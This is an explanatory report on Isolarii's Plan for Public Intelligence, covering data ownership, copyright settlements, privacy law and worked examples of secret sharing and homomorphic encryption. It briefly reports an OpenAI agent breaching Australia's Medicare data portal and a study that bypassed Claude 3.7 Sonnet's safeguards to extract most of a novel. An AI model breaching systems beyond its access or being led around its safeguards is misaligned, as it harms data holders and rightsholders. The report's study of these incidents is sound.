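# The Plan for Public Intelligence: Isolarii's proposal to reform American technology

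## What is the Plan for Public Intelligence, and who wrote it?

Isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (P4PI) is a long memo about who should hold the data that computers work on, and on what terms others may use it. Isolarii, a small publisher of literature, art and essays, put the memo online in November 2026 with the subtitle "A democratic reformation of American tech". The memo proposes that people and public institutions keep their own data, and that companies, researchers and others get permission to run particular computations on it instead of receiving a copy. Public universities would be central to the arrangement.

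Suppose a drug company wants to know which patients react badly to a medicine, and a university hospital has the records. Often the hospital must either give the company a copy under contract or refuse. Under the plan, the records would stay where they are. The hospital and the company would agree on one calculation, and the company would learn only the result.

"Public intelligence" is Isolarii's name for a shared technical and institutional system for using knowledge and data of every kind, with AI as only one of its uses. The plan's rules would apply only to what the memo calls inputs, meaning the data that developers train a model on or let it consult in use. Isolarii states twice in the introduction that the plan does not govern the models themselves or what they produce. This is a large restriction for a document with "reformation" in its subtitle, because nothing in the plan would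 directly stop a company from building or releasing any model it could find the data for.

### The press

Sebastian Clark and India Ennenga launched Isolarii from New York in 2020, during lockdown, as a subscription series that sends members a pocket-sized book every two months. Clavarino, who profiled the pair for the magazine *Air Mail* in 2022, calls both founders. The distributor Les presses du réel, in its entry *ISOLARII*, credits Clark as founder "with India Ennenga". Clark grew up in Tasmania and met Ennenga, an actress, at Brown University.

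ArtReview's *Isolarii Books Fight Against the Endless Scroll* traces the press's name to the *isolarii*, or "island books", a Venetian genre that flourished from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century. These books mixed maps of the Mediterranean with hearsay, poetry and fact. The press's own format dates back to 2014, when Clark went to China to research labour rights and ended up working in an iPhone factory in Dongguan. While he was there, Ennenga sent him René Daumal's small novel *Mount Analogue*, which Clark described to Clavarino as "the anti-iPhone". The books they went on to make copy the phone's text size and number of words per line. Ennenga told ArtReview, "We're not Luddites, but we're resistant to the automation of thought."

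The catalogue ranges from Russian feminist poetry to a 1978 essay by Philip K. Dick, and nothing in it looks much like a policy paper. But the founders had larger plans early on. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the press departed from print to publish the writer Yevgenia Belorusets's war diary online each day, and Clavarino reported that the founders meant to build a larger media company. In Anderson's interview *Books by ISOLARII*, conducted when the press had only three titles out, Clark spoke of a lost "agency", the ability of people "to lead the lives they want to lead", and thought that better stories would help restore it. In the author's note to the plan, Clark uses nearly the same words to describe the crisis behind both AI and education. By 2026 the proposed remedy had become a new technical and political basis for sharing knowledge.

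### From book numbers to data

Clark signed that note on August 31, 2026, about two months before the date on the plan. The note is the main source for how a publisher came to write about computation. Clark tells the story as a series of detours from one idea, an "ISBN 2.0".

An ISBN identifies one edition of a book so that shops and libraries everywhere can order and catalogue it. Clark wanted something comparable for a person, a way to own one's likeness now that software can imitate how someone looks, talks or writes. The analogy is loose, because an ISBN confers no rights (copyright does that), and a number attached to a face or a prose style would not by itself stop anyone from copying it. The owner of a likeness would also need a way to control its use, and the rest of the route can be read as a search for one.

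It led first to the Hollywood studios and what Clark calls their aging legal architectures, and then to researchers around Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator). After that it led to university libraries, where the press worked on new data structures. Clark writes that Isolarii got an unusually close view of the agreements AI laboratories have sought with institutions for access to the institutions' data. This would be valuable first-hand evidence, but the note names no studio, library or agreement, so readers have to take it on trust.

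To explain the original idea, Clark also quotes the press's founding statement that "the humanism of the past five hundred years" is dead. In the fuller text, reproduced by the bookseller sfkb.at, the ecological objection was that humanism had treated man as exceptional and so "opened the abyss of extinction". Clark now applies the line to ideas that take on a computational life apart from the people who had them.

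### Whose ideas the plan draws on

Clark says in the note that the plan draws extensively on people the press has known over the past decade, and that any contribution of its own lies in how their ideas on "property, networks, education, and civic action" fit together. The ideas on property and networks are easy to trace to Jo Guldi, a historian who has written about struggles over land, and Wendy Chun, a media scholar known for work on networks. Most of the other names come from art and literature, among them Belorusets, the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist, the novelist Rana Dasgupta and the artists Adrián Villar Rojas and Philippe Parreno. Clark also mentions time spent with Forensic Architecture, a London group that reconstructs human rights abuses from images and spatial data, and with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. Clark names MDAC, Armature Globale and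 YY Exchange as well, but doesn't explain what they are.

The technical core comes from the Ethereum circle. Vitalik Buterin created Ethereum at nineteen and has since become an essayist on technology. Fortune (2023) reported on his 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism", a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Isolarii published the essay as a book, which the bookseller After 8 Books dates to 2025 in its *My Techno-Optimism* listing. Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for accelerationism, the wish to speed technology up, and "d" can stand for defensive, democratic or decentralised. The blurb in Perimeter Books' *My Techno-Optimism* listing describes cryptography as "our de facto skin", a protection for our likeness and intellect as well as our savings. Isolarii's catalogue therefore already linked owning one's likeness with encrypting one's data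 a year before the plan.

The note also thanks 0xPARC, a research group that works on what its members call programmable cryptography. Two of its co-founders, Justin Glibert and a developer who goes by gubsheep, shared a programme on the subject with Buterin at Devcon (2024), the Ethereum developers' conference. Older cryptography mostly keeps a message secret or proves who sent it. In *Keynote*, gubsheep (2024) defines the newer kind as letting arbitrary programs run "inside of" or "on top of" encrypted or otherwise protected objects, so that a computer can work on information it cannot read, or prove that it did the work correctly. Isolarii's whole proposal depends on this being possible at a useful scale and price. The abstract of gubsheep's talk discusses how these methods might reshape the internet over the next fifty years, a long timeline for technology that a university would have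 to buy and run.

Clark ends by discussing two dead writers whose legacies the press has tried to help look after. David Graeber was an anthropologist who studied debt and an organiser in the Occupy movement. Édouard Glissant, a poet and philosopher from Martinique, defended a "right to opacity", by which people may live with others and be respected by them without first making themselves fully understandable. The title of the plan's conclusion begins with the word "Opacity", which seems clearly to come from Glissant. Ennenga told Anderson that the press took from Glissant the image of the archipelago, whose islands share a history and stay autonomous. A fair technical equivalent would be a hospital that lets others compute on its records without seeing them.

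None of these people has signed the plan, and only Clark signed the note. Crediting someone for ideas doesn't show that they agree with what Isolarii built from them. Searches of news and the web up to early December 2026 found no review of the plan, and no university, government body or company that had offered to back or try it. This is weak evidence about its merits or prospects, since the document was then at most five weeks old and search indexes can lag by months.

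### How the plan is laid out

The memo is in numbered paragraphs, like a legal or philosophical treatise. Isolarii opens with a diagnosis and then announces five components of public intelligence. The introduction gives these paragraph ranges:

| Part | Paragraphs | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: appropriation and liability | 1–52 | How companies gathered data, and why holding it has become a burden |
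| A separation of powers for computation | 53–61 | Whoever holds data should not be whoever computes over it |
| Markets in computational rights and data | 62–84 | Trade in permission for one agreed use, which Isolarii calls a "computational warrant" |
| The public university | 86–117 | Universities as the anchor of the new system |

The next headings are for open silicon (chips whose designs anyone can inspect and reuse), for cooperative infrastructure and affordability, and for a conclusion on opacity, sovereignty and personhood. This report infers from the headings that open silicon and cooperative infrastructure are the fourth and fifth components. Its account of the plan is based on the author's note, the headings and the introduction as far as its summary of the university proposals, not on the numbered paragraphs.

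The diagnosis takes up 52 paragraphs, the university 32 and the markets 23. The separation of powers, which Isolarii describes as the kernel of an end to "surveillance capitalism" (business built on collecting data about people), takes up only nine. Clark prepares the reader for this emphasis in the note, first describing a new regime for data, institutions and infrastructure, then saying that the focus is narrower, "a reinvention of the public university".

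It is less clear which public the plan is meant to serve. The subtitle refers to a reformation of American technology, and the introduction starts with the history of Silicon Valley and Stanford University. But Clark calls the crises of AI and education global and looks to current university students for change, saying their generation has "already shaken governments from Kathmandu to Delhi, Nairobi to Belgrade". Public universities in those places operate under different laws and budgets from American ones, so a plan designed around American universities may not work there.

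Isolarii contrasts the plan with Google, which it says built "a private architecture over public information" by indexing web pages that anyone could read and owning the index. The plan would be "a public architecture for private information". Medical files, unpublished research and personal correspondence would stay closed to outsiders, but the public would own the system for querying them. Isolarii prefers this to better-known remedies, such as a halt to building data centres or a public share in AI companies' stock, because it thinks they don't change the terms on which companies obtain data.

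### Training, inference and why models need data

The Plan for Public Intelligence assumes that the public can gain some control over AI through data. How much control depends on how a model uses data, which it does at two separate stages.

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text with the continuation hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every word (or, more precisely, word fragment) that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; at 0.6 it would be about 0.51. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats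 this over trillions of words. The final weights reflect patterns in the text. The model has no file of the documents, though it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in the training text.

Inference is the use of a trained model, during which its weights stay fixed. A user types a request. The model computes probabilities for the next word, the software picks a word and adds it to the text, and these steps repeat until the answer is complete. Anything else given to the model, such as a patient's record, a firm's accounts or web search results, shapes the answer in the same way as the request. It doesn't change the weights unless the operator saves it and trains the model on it later.

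Data is easier to control at inference than after training. Once a model has trained on a document, the document's influence is spread across billions of numbers, and removing it cleanly may mean training the model again without it. When a model consults data at inference, the data's holder can refuse the next request. A right to permit or forbid each use therefore gives more control over a hospital's live records than over a novel that went into a training set years ago.

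In the introduction, Isolarii describes language models as "sophisticated mechanisms for recompiling and repurposing data" and sums them up as "no ghost, just a shell". The second phrase is the title of a project that Parreno began in 1999 with another artist, Pierre Huyghe. They bought the rights to a manga character, lent it to other artists and finally signed the rights over to the character itself. Isolarii is right that models depend on their inputs, but "recompiling" omits part of how they are trained. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and computer code, and the models' own attempts become the training material. This kind of training needs much less of other people's data, so a plan that governs only inputs has less control over it.

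## What does the plan say is wrong with how data is held today?

Isolarii identifies two problems, which the plan's headings call appropriation and liability. It argues that companies took data from people and institutions with no fair procedure for asking or paying. Meanwhile, it says, holding data became so risky that it paralysed civic institutions, and it expects the same burden to "paralyse models too". The two claims are a little hard to reconcile, because companies have raced to collect data despite the risk. This is probably because an AI company can earn enough from data to make the risk worthwhile, while a school district or public hospital usually can't.

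### Enclosure, first and second

Isolarii calls the accumulation of data "a land grab whose only historical equivalent is Enclosure". For centuries, much English farmland lay in open fields and commons. Villagers who owned no land could still have the right to graze a cow on the common, cut turf for fuel or gather grain left after the harvest. Landowners began ending these arrangements piecemeal in the Tudor period, and later did so mostly through Parliament. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, covering about a fifth of England. Commissioners surveyed each parish and gave the owners separate plots in exchange for the old rights. Villagers who had used the common by custom, with no document to prove it, often got nothing.

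Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, found that enclosure led to higher crop yields as well as more unequal landholding. AI companies could similarly argue that mass copying has benefits, so the analogy doesn't by itself show that the copying was a mistake. It mainly draws attention to who gained.

Others had applied the comparison to enclosure to information long before the plan. The legal scholar James Boyle made it famous in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003), which objected to longer copyrights, patents on genes and new rights over databases. Boyle argued that lawmakers were turning facts and ideas that anyone could use into private property. Isolarii makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AI companies copy what others made, and proposes a new set of rights over the use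 of that material. A reader who agreed with Boyle in 2003 could fairly see the plan's market in permissions as more enclosure. Isolarii can reply that medical records and private letters were never a commons, so a system for sharing them encloses nothing. That reply works for medical records but is less convincing for web pages, which anyone could read.

The analogy is also weak because land is what economists call rival, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's. Villagers had nowhere to graze their cows once a landlord fenced the common, but a company can copy a novel without taking it away from the novelist or its readers.

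People can still lose a lot when their work or data is copied. A writer whose book is already in a company's training set can no longer bargain by threatening to withhold it, and has to sue to get paid at all. Writers and publishers can also lose income if the copy helps build a substitute. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when no summary appeared. People also lose control over how their information is used. Someone who wrote about an illness on a patients' forum has no say in whether an insurer later uses a model trained on the post.

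The public can also lose access to the open web. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the websites behind several large training sets, examining their instructions to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. In a single year, sites representing about 5% of the text in one widely used set closed themselves entirely to AI crawlers. Among that set's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. Of the developments described here, this most closely resembles enclosure, and those restricting access are mostly publishers defending themselves. Their restrictions can also shut out archivists and academic researchers.

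### What it means to call data a factor of production

A factor of production is an input, such as labour or machinery, that a firm combines with others to make something. Isolarii says data has become one in "the strictest economic sense" and is gradually absorbing land, labour and capital. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2019) give good support for the first claim in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They divide information into ideas, which are instructions for making something, and data, which is all other information. For example, the software that drives a car is an idea, while the sensor readings and drivers' actions that engineers train it on are data.

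Jones and Tonetti start from the fact that data is nonrival: any number of firms can use the same million medical images at once. Their simplest model has N similar firms, each with ν workers. A firm's output Y depends on its workers and on the data D available to it:

Y = D^η × ν

The exponent η, between 0 and 1, measures how much data matters. Each unit of output also generates a unit of data when someone uses it, as each mile in a Tesla does. If a firm may use a share x of its own data and a share s of everyone else's, and α is the weight on its own, then

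D = [αx + (1 − α)sN] × Y

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Y = ([αx + (1 − α)sN]^η × ν)^(1/(1 − η))

The number of firms, N, multiplies only the shared data, so sharing matters more in a larger economy. As an illustration, suppose that there are 100 firms, that η is 0.1, that the two kinds of data have equal weight and that each firm uses all of its own data. With no sharing, the square bracket equals 0.5. If each firm may use a tenth of the others' data, the bracket rises to 5.5 and output per firm is about 31% higher than with no sharing. With full sharing, the bracket is 50.5 and output per firm is about 67% higher. Nearly half the gain from full sharing comes from the first tenth. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, and Jones and Tonetti note rival work in which the returns to data are bounded.

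Their fuller model compares outcomes under different owners of data. Firms that own data may hoard it, because a competitor could use it to displace them. They may also respect their customers' privacy too little. When consumers own the data, they weigh privacy against payment and sell to many buyers, and for a broad range of assumptions the result is close to the best possible. This supports the plan's view that the people the data comes from should decide how it is used.

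But in the same model, when a government sharply limits the use of data to protect privacy, the economic loss may be larger than the gain in privacy. Isolarii's permission system could do the same damage if it were slow, expensive or too restrictive. The model's good result also depends on assuming that consumers can't commit to selling to only one firm. Jones and Tonetti argue in *Consumers should own their data* that exclusive rights harm society because they inhibit competition. If a university sold exclusive permissions to whichever AI company paid most, much of the benefit of nonrivalry would disappear.

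Jones and Tonetti deliberately leave out some harms, such as firms using data to charge a customer more or refuse someone insurance. *Is data nonrivalrous?*, an article from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, objects that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Neither point supports Isolarii's stronger claim that data is absorbing the other factors of production. In Jones and Tonetti's model, data makes workers more productive and doesn't replace them.

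### Is there really no market?

According to Isolarii, society has no "general market architecture" for data, only brokers of bulk licences and training agreements, who act as "bucket shops". A bucket shop was a storefront, common in the United States around 1900, where customers bet on share prices without anyone buying a share. The comparison conveys how murky the trade is but misdescribes how it works, because the buyer of a bulk data licence usually does receive the data.

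Personal data is traded on a large scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII* describes commercially available information as a vast ecosystem of personal data that buyers can easily obtain or license. This supports Isolarii's criticism, since the people described in the data rarely take part in the sale.

The claim fits published writing less well, because many publishers now deal directly with AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed in 2024 to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors a three-year licence that would let a company train AI on their books for $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. News reports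 identified the company as Microsoft. These are private contracts between large companies, and outsiders mostly learn their terms from leaks.

Other attempts are more general. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, began testing a scheme called pay-per-crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the site can respond with a standard "payment required" code and a price. The crawler's operator either agrees to pay or leaves without the page, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. Two months later a group that included Reddit and Yahoo backed Really Simple Licensing, a format for stating a website's terms so that software can read them. The terms might include a fee per crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. A crawler's operator can ignore the terms unless a gatekeeper like Cloudflare or a court enforces them.

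By the time the plan came out, a market for web text had already begun to form, with posted prices and machine-readable terms. Isolarii's criticism is stronger for unpublished records, since none of these schemes would help a drug company that wanted to get one answer from a hospital's files.

### What the courts allow, and what a book was worth

In the United States, whether AI companies need a licence depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on its market.

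The leading case is Bartz v. Anthropic, which three authors brought in 2024 against the company that makes the Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books without permission was fair use if the company had acquired them legally, but downloading them from pirate libraries was not, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026) explains. The ruling on training bound only the three named authors. In the same month, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta on the evidence before the court but said that copying books without permission to train models would often be illegal, because large amounts of machine-written text could harm the market for the originals.

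On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, then ruled that the AI developer ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from its rival Westlaw. As The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open. Under Alsup's approach, a company that buys one copy of a book owes nothing more for training on it. If that approach prevails, most of what Isolarii calls appropriation will be lawful, and a new market in permissions would need a new law or a technical barrier to make anyone pay.

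Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) dates final approval to July 20, 2026. Rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, according to Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The whole fund comes to about $3,405 per claimed work, but lawyers and administrators are paid first. The judge cut the lawyers' request from $187.5 million to $101,561,111, and Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Bartz v. Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) lists the other main deductions. The table uses the lawyers' own figure for litigation expenses.

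| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Litigation expenses | −$2,779,950 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named authors | −$45,000 |
| Left for rightsholders | $1,377,393,939 |
| **Per claimed work (440,490 works)** | **about $3,127** |

The official Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Site announced a first instalment of about 70% of each award for the week of November 23, 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts that instalment at $2,203.56 a book, which implies a total near $3,150. Interest may account for the difference. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* gives a slightly higher count of 447,576 claimed works, which would lower the payment to about $3,077.

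Most authors will not receive the full amount, because the default for trade and university-press books is an even split with the publisher. Strauss (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement Update*, reports that the publisher Bloomsbury said the settlement included 14,087 of its titles. At $1,500 each, Bloomsbury would receive about $21 million.

The money went only to books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had reportedly downloaded about seven million copies, but fewer than 500,000 works qualified. Writer Beware takes this to mean that about 7% of the pirated works were paid for. The true share of distinct works is higher, because the seven million copies included duplicates. More usefully, Writer Beware observes that the fundamental problem is the lack of any comprehensive registry of published works. This is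 encouraging evidence for a press that began with the idea of an "ISBN 2.0", because it is hard to pay for a right that nobody can match to a work or an owner.

The settlement is still weak evidence of what training data is worth. Alsup had allowed the authors' class to sue only over piracy, so the $3,127 compensates them for how Anthropic acquired the books, not for its training on them. The Associated Press wrote in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (ABC News, 2026) that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic, however, told the court that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The settlement also covers only copying up to August 25, 2025. Authors kept their right to sue over future conduct and over model outputs, which Isolarii's plan leaves alone.

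### The cost of holding records

Isolarii's second complaint is that the people who hold the data are afraid to use it. Their fear has a legal basis. In the United States, a school or university that takes federal education funding must follow FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974. It generally needs a student's written consent to disclose identifiable records, and it can in principle lose its federal funding for violations. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must follow HIPAA, a 1996 health law whose rules restrict disclosure and require security measures. After a breach, they must notify each affected patient within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, they must also promptly notify the federal government and usually the local media. A public university with a teaching hospital must comply with both laws and determine which one applies to each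 file.

Anyone who holds records can also receive a subpoena for them. FERPA allows a university to hand over student records in response to a lawful subpoena, usually after trying to warn the student. In 2025, the court in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI would have had nothing to hand over if it had never kept the logs. Government demands for university data raise the same problem more acutely.

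Stored data can also be stolen. Columbia University reported to Maine's attorney general in August 2025 that an intruder had taken data on 868,969 people. The files included Social Security numbers, academic histories, financial aid details and some health information about students, applicants and employees. Someone Columbia had rejected years earlier could be among the victims. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* estimated the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States. IBM sells security services, so it has an interest in high estimates, but a small college would struggle to absorb costs of this size.

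Suppliers can make the problem worse. In December 2024 a college student used stolen login details to break into PowerSchool, whose software many North American schools use to keep their records. US prosecutors said the theft involved more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. A single intrusion could expose so many records because thousands of school districts had moved them to the same company. This is good evidence for Isolarii's view that copying data to whoever processes it multiplies the danger.

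"Paralysed" still overstates the law's effect on civic institutions. FERPA lets schools share records for certain studies under a written agreement. HIPAA lets hospitals release data once they have removed the identifying details or, under a contract, share data with only some of those details removed. Medical researchers routinely use both routes. Liability is also not the only reason data sits idle. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hoard data to keep competitors out. The right kind of legal duty can even increase the supply of data. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Miller and Tucker, who found that people took up genetic testing more readily under privacy rules that let them control further disclosure.

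### Data as an "attack surface"

Isolarii adds a newer danger, describing data as a "vast attack surface vulnerable to misaligned artificial intelligence". An attack surface is the set of points where an intruder might get into a computer system. Strictly speaking, data is what the intruder wants, and the attack surface is the software around it. But an organisation that stores more data in more places usually runs more of this software, so its attack surface tends to grow with its data.

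That software came under much more scrutiny in 2026. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Repairs have lagged. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found, and VulnCheck, in a critical review of the ledger, counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). A university's IT office, with old systems and a small staff, is badly placed to keep up.

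A case close to the one Isolarii has in mind occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a model acting on a computer with some independence, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), reported that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach shows that an AI agent can get into a public health system without a human thief directing it. It is weaker evidence for the plan's remedy, because the data was already held by a public body rather than an AI company, as Isolarii wants. Keeping records at the source removes the extra copies, but the source still has to protect the records it holds.

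### Will liability paralyse models?

Isolarii predicts that the burden now falling on institutions will soon stop the models as well. That would require a model to inherit the legal problems of its training data, and in some respects it does. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue, to see how much of the original they would reproduce. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Under a similar procedure, GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% before refusing to continue. Companies have since replaced both models. The difference between the two results suggests that developers have some control over how much training text a model reproduces. Removing duplicates from the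 training text also reduces this.

Courts disagree about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models counted as copies inside the models. The same month, a London judge held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it didn't store them. Both were first-instance decisions. If other courts adopted the Munich court's view, a company could face a claim for every copy of the model it distributed.

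The company could not easily fix the problem by deleting the work, because retraining a large model without it is extremely expensive. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model's weights so that it stops producing certain material. Often the material is only hidden. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models after unlearning. When the method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the model kept on average about 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Rounding the weights to shorter numbers, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%.

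Regulators have occasionally taken the drastic step of ordering a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. A similar order against a leading language model would be paralyzing.

Nothing of the kind has happened to the large AI companies. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies that came from them, but the settlement doesn't require it to withdraw a model. It had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million, and the payment fell due early only because the company went public in an $81.3 billion offering, as Entangled Text reported. The entire settlement comes to less than 2% of the offering. OpenAI has kept releasing new generations of models since the New York Times sued it in December 2023. New cases keep coming, including a class action that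 Elsevier and other publishers filed against Meta in May 2026, and so far the companies have treated them as a routine business expense.

Having to pay $1.5 billion would put most smaller developers out of business, so liability may do more to reduce the number of companies training models than to stop the largest ones. Its strongest effect comes earlier, when a hospital's lawyers advise against releasing its records and no model can be trained on them.

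## How can someone compute on data without holding it?

The first component of public intelligence in Isolarii's plan is a rule that whoever holds data should not also compute on it. Today the same company usually does both. A hospital that wants a cloud company to analyse its scans uploads them, and a phone app that needs someone's location sends it to the developer's servers. Encryption protects the data in transit and in storage, but ordinary software has to decrypt it to work on it, so whoever runs the software can read the data, copy it and use it for something else.

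If a hospital lets outsiders compute on its records, it needs assurance that they will see only the agreed result. The outsiders need assurance that the result is correct, because they can't look at the records. Isolarii says the "nascent field" of programmable cryptography makes it possible to separate holding data from computing on it. The term covers several methods that protect different things, and each still requires trusting somebody.

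### The origin of "programmable cryptography"

The term "programmable cryptography" spread from 0xPARC, the research group that Clark thanks in the author's note. According to the cryptography company TACEO, it became more widely known at ProgCrypto, a two-day event in 2023, where Buterin presented it in his opening talk as a key part of d/acc. *Programmable Cryptography (Part 1)*, an essay by gubsheep, gives the fullest account. Cryptographers used to design a new protocol, and sometimes new mathematics, for each job, such as signing a message or showing that a secret number lies between two limits. The essay compares the shift to programmable methods with the leap from an alarm clock to a general-purpose processor.

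"Nascent" describes the engineering better than the ideas, since cryptographers worked out multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s and Craig Gentry built the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme in 2009. gubsheep adds the claim that these methods have recently become practical for developers and will matter most in combination, much as memory chips and fibre-optic cables did once they were parts of a larger computing system. Academics also use the term "programmable cryptography". In a job talk, the Stanford researcher Alex Ozdemir presented it as the answer to the old problem that encryption secures data but prevents its use.

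The most ambitious idea in gubsheep's essay is the "cryptomata", a program that nobody can stop, alter or look inside. A cryptomata could store genetic data donated by volunteers and answer researchers' questions without anyone seeing a genome. Isolarii wants a university to do something close to this, but a cryptomata could do it without one. However, gubsheep says researchers still lack a satisfactory design even in theory, so a plan for the near future has to rely on simpler tools.

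### Secret sharing

Suppose three universities have 12, 30 and 25 patients who had a rare reaction to a drug. They want to know the total, but none will reveal its own count. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret. Its simplest form is additive secret sharing.

The arithmetic is modulo 101, which means the numbers start again at 0 after 100. University A picks two random numbers between 0 and 100, say 40 and 55, then works out the third number that makes the total equal its count. This is 18, because 40 + 55 + 18 = 113, which becomes 12. University A sends each number, called a share, to a different server, and the other universities do the same.

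| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 40 | 55 | 18 | 12 |
| University B | 77 | 9 | 45 | 30 |
| University C | 3 | 60 | 63 | 25 |
| **Server's total** | **19** | **23** | **25** | **67** |

Each server adds up its column and publishes only the total. The three totals sum to 67, which is the true number of patients.

Server 1 has received 40 from University A, but it can't infer anything about A's count from that number, because equally many pairs of other shares would produce each count from 0 to 100. Even if Servers 1 and 2 combined their shares, they would learn nothing about A's count, however fast their computers were, because the missing share could be any number.

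Multiplication is harder, because the servers would have to multiply shares that they can't show each other. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. The servers hold shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c, without knowing any of the three. To multiply x by y, they jointly reveal x − a and y − b, which look random to everyone. They then use the identity

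xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

If x is 12, y is 30, a is 7 and b is 20, then c is 140, or 39 modulo 101. The servers reveal the differences 5 and 10. The right-hand side is 39 + 100 + 70 + 50 = 259, which is 57 modulo 101. The direct product, 12 × 30 = 360, is also 57 modulo 101. Each server only has to multiply its own shares by the revealed numbers and add, so the product stays split into shares. Additions and multiplications are enough to build any calculation of fixed length, including a regression or one run of an AI model, though the servers must exchange messages to multiply.

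The universities have to trust that at least one server won't collude with the others. Three servers that belong to the same cloud company, or that the same court can search, would give little protection. The universities also have to trust each other to enter true counts. A faulty server could publish a wrong total unless the protocol includes extra checks, as the more elaborate versions do. The total also reveals some information, because University A can subtract its own 12 cases and learn that the other two universities had 55 between them.

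### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one computer to do the computation. The hospital encrypts its records and sends them to that computer, which processes them without decrypting them. Only someone with the key can read the answer.

A toy scheme shows how this is possible, though the numbers are much too small to be secure. The hospital's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a single digit, it adds a small random multiple of 10 and a large random multiple of 1,009:

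- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + (52 × 1,009) = 52,491
- 4 becomes 4 + 30 + (87 × 1,009) = 87,817

To decrypt a number, the hospital divides by 1,009 and takes the last digit of the remainder. A drug company that doesn't know the key can still add the two encrypted numbers, which gives 140,308. When the hospital divides this by 1,009, the remainder is 57. The last digit is 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

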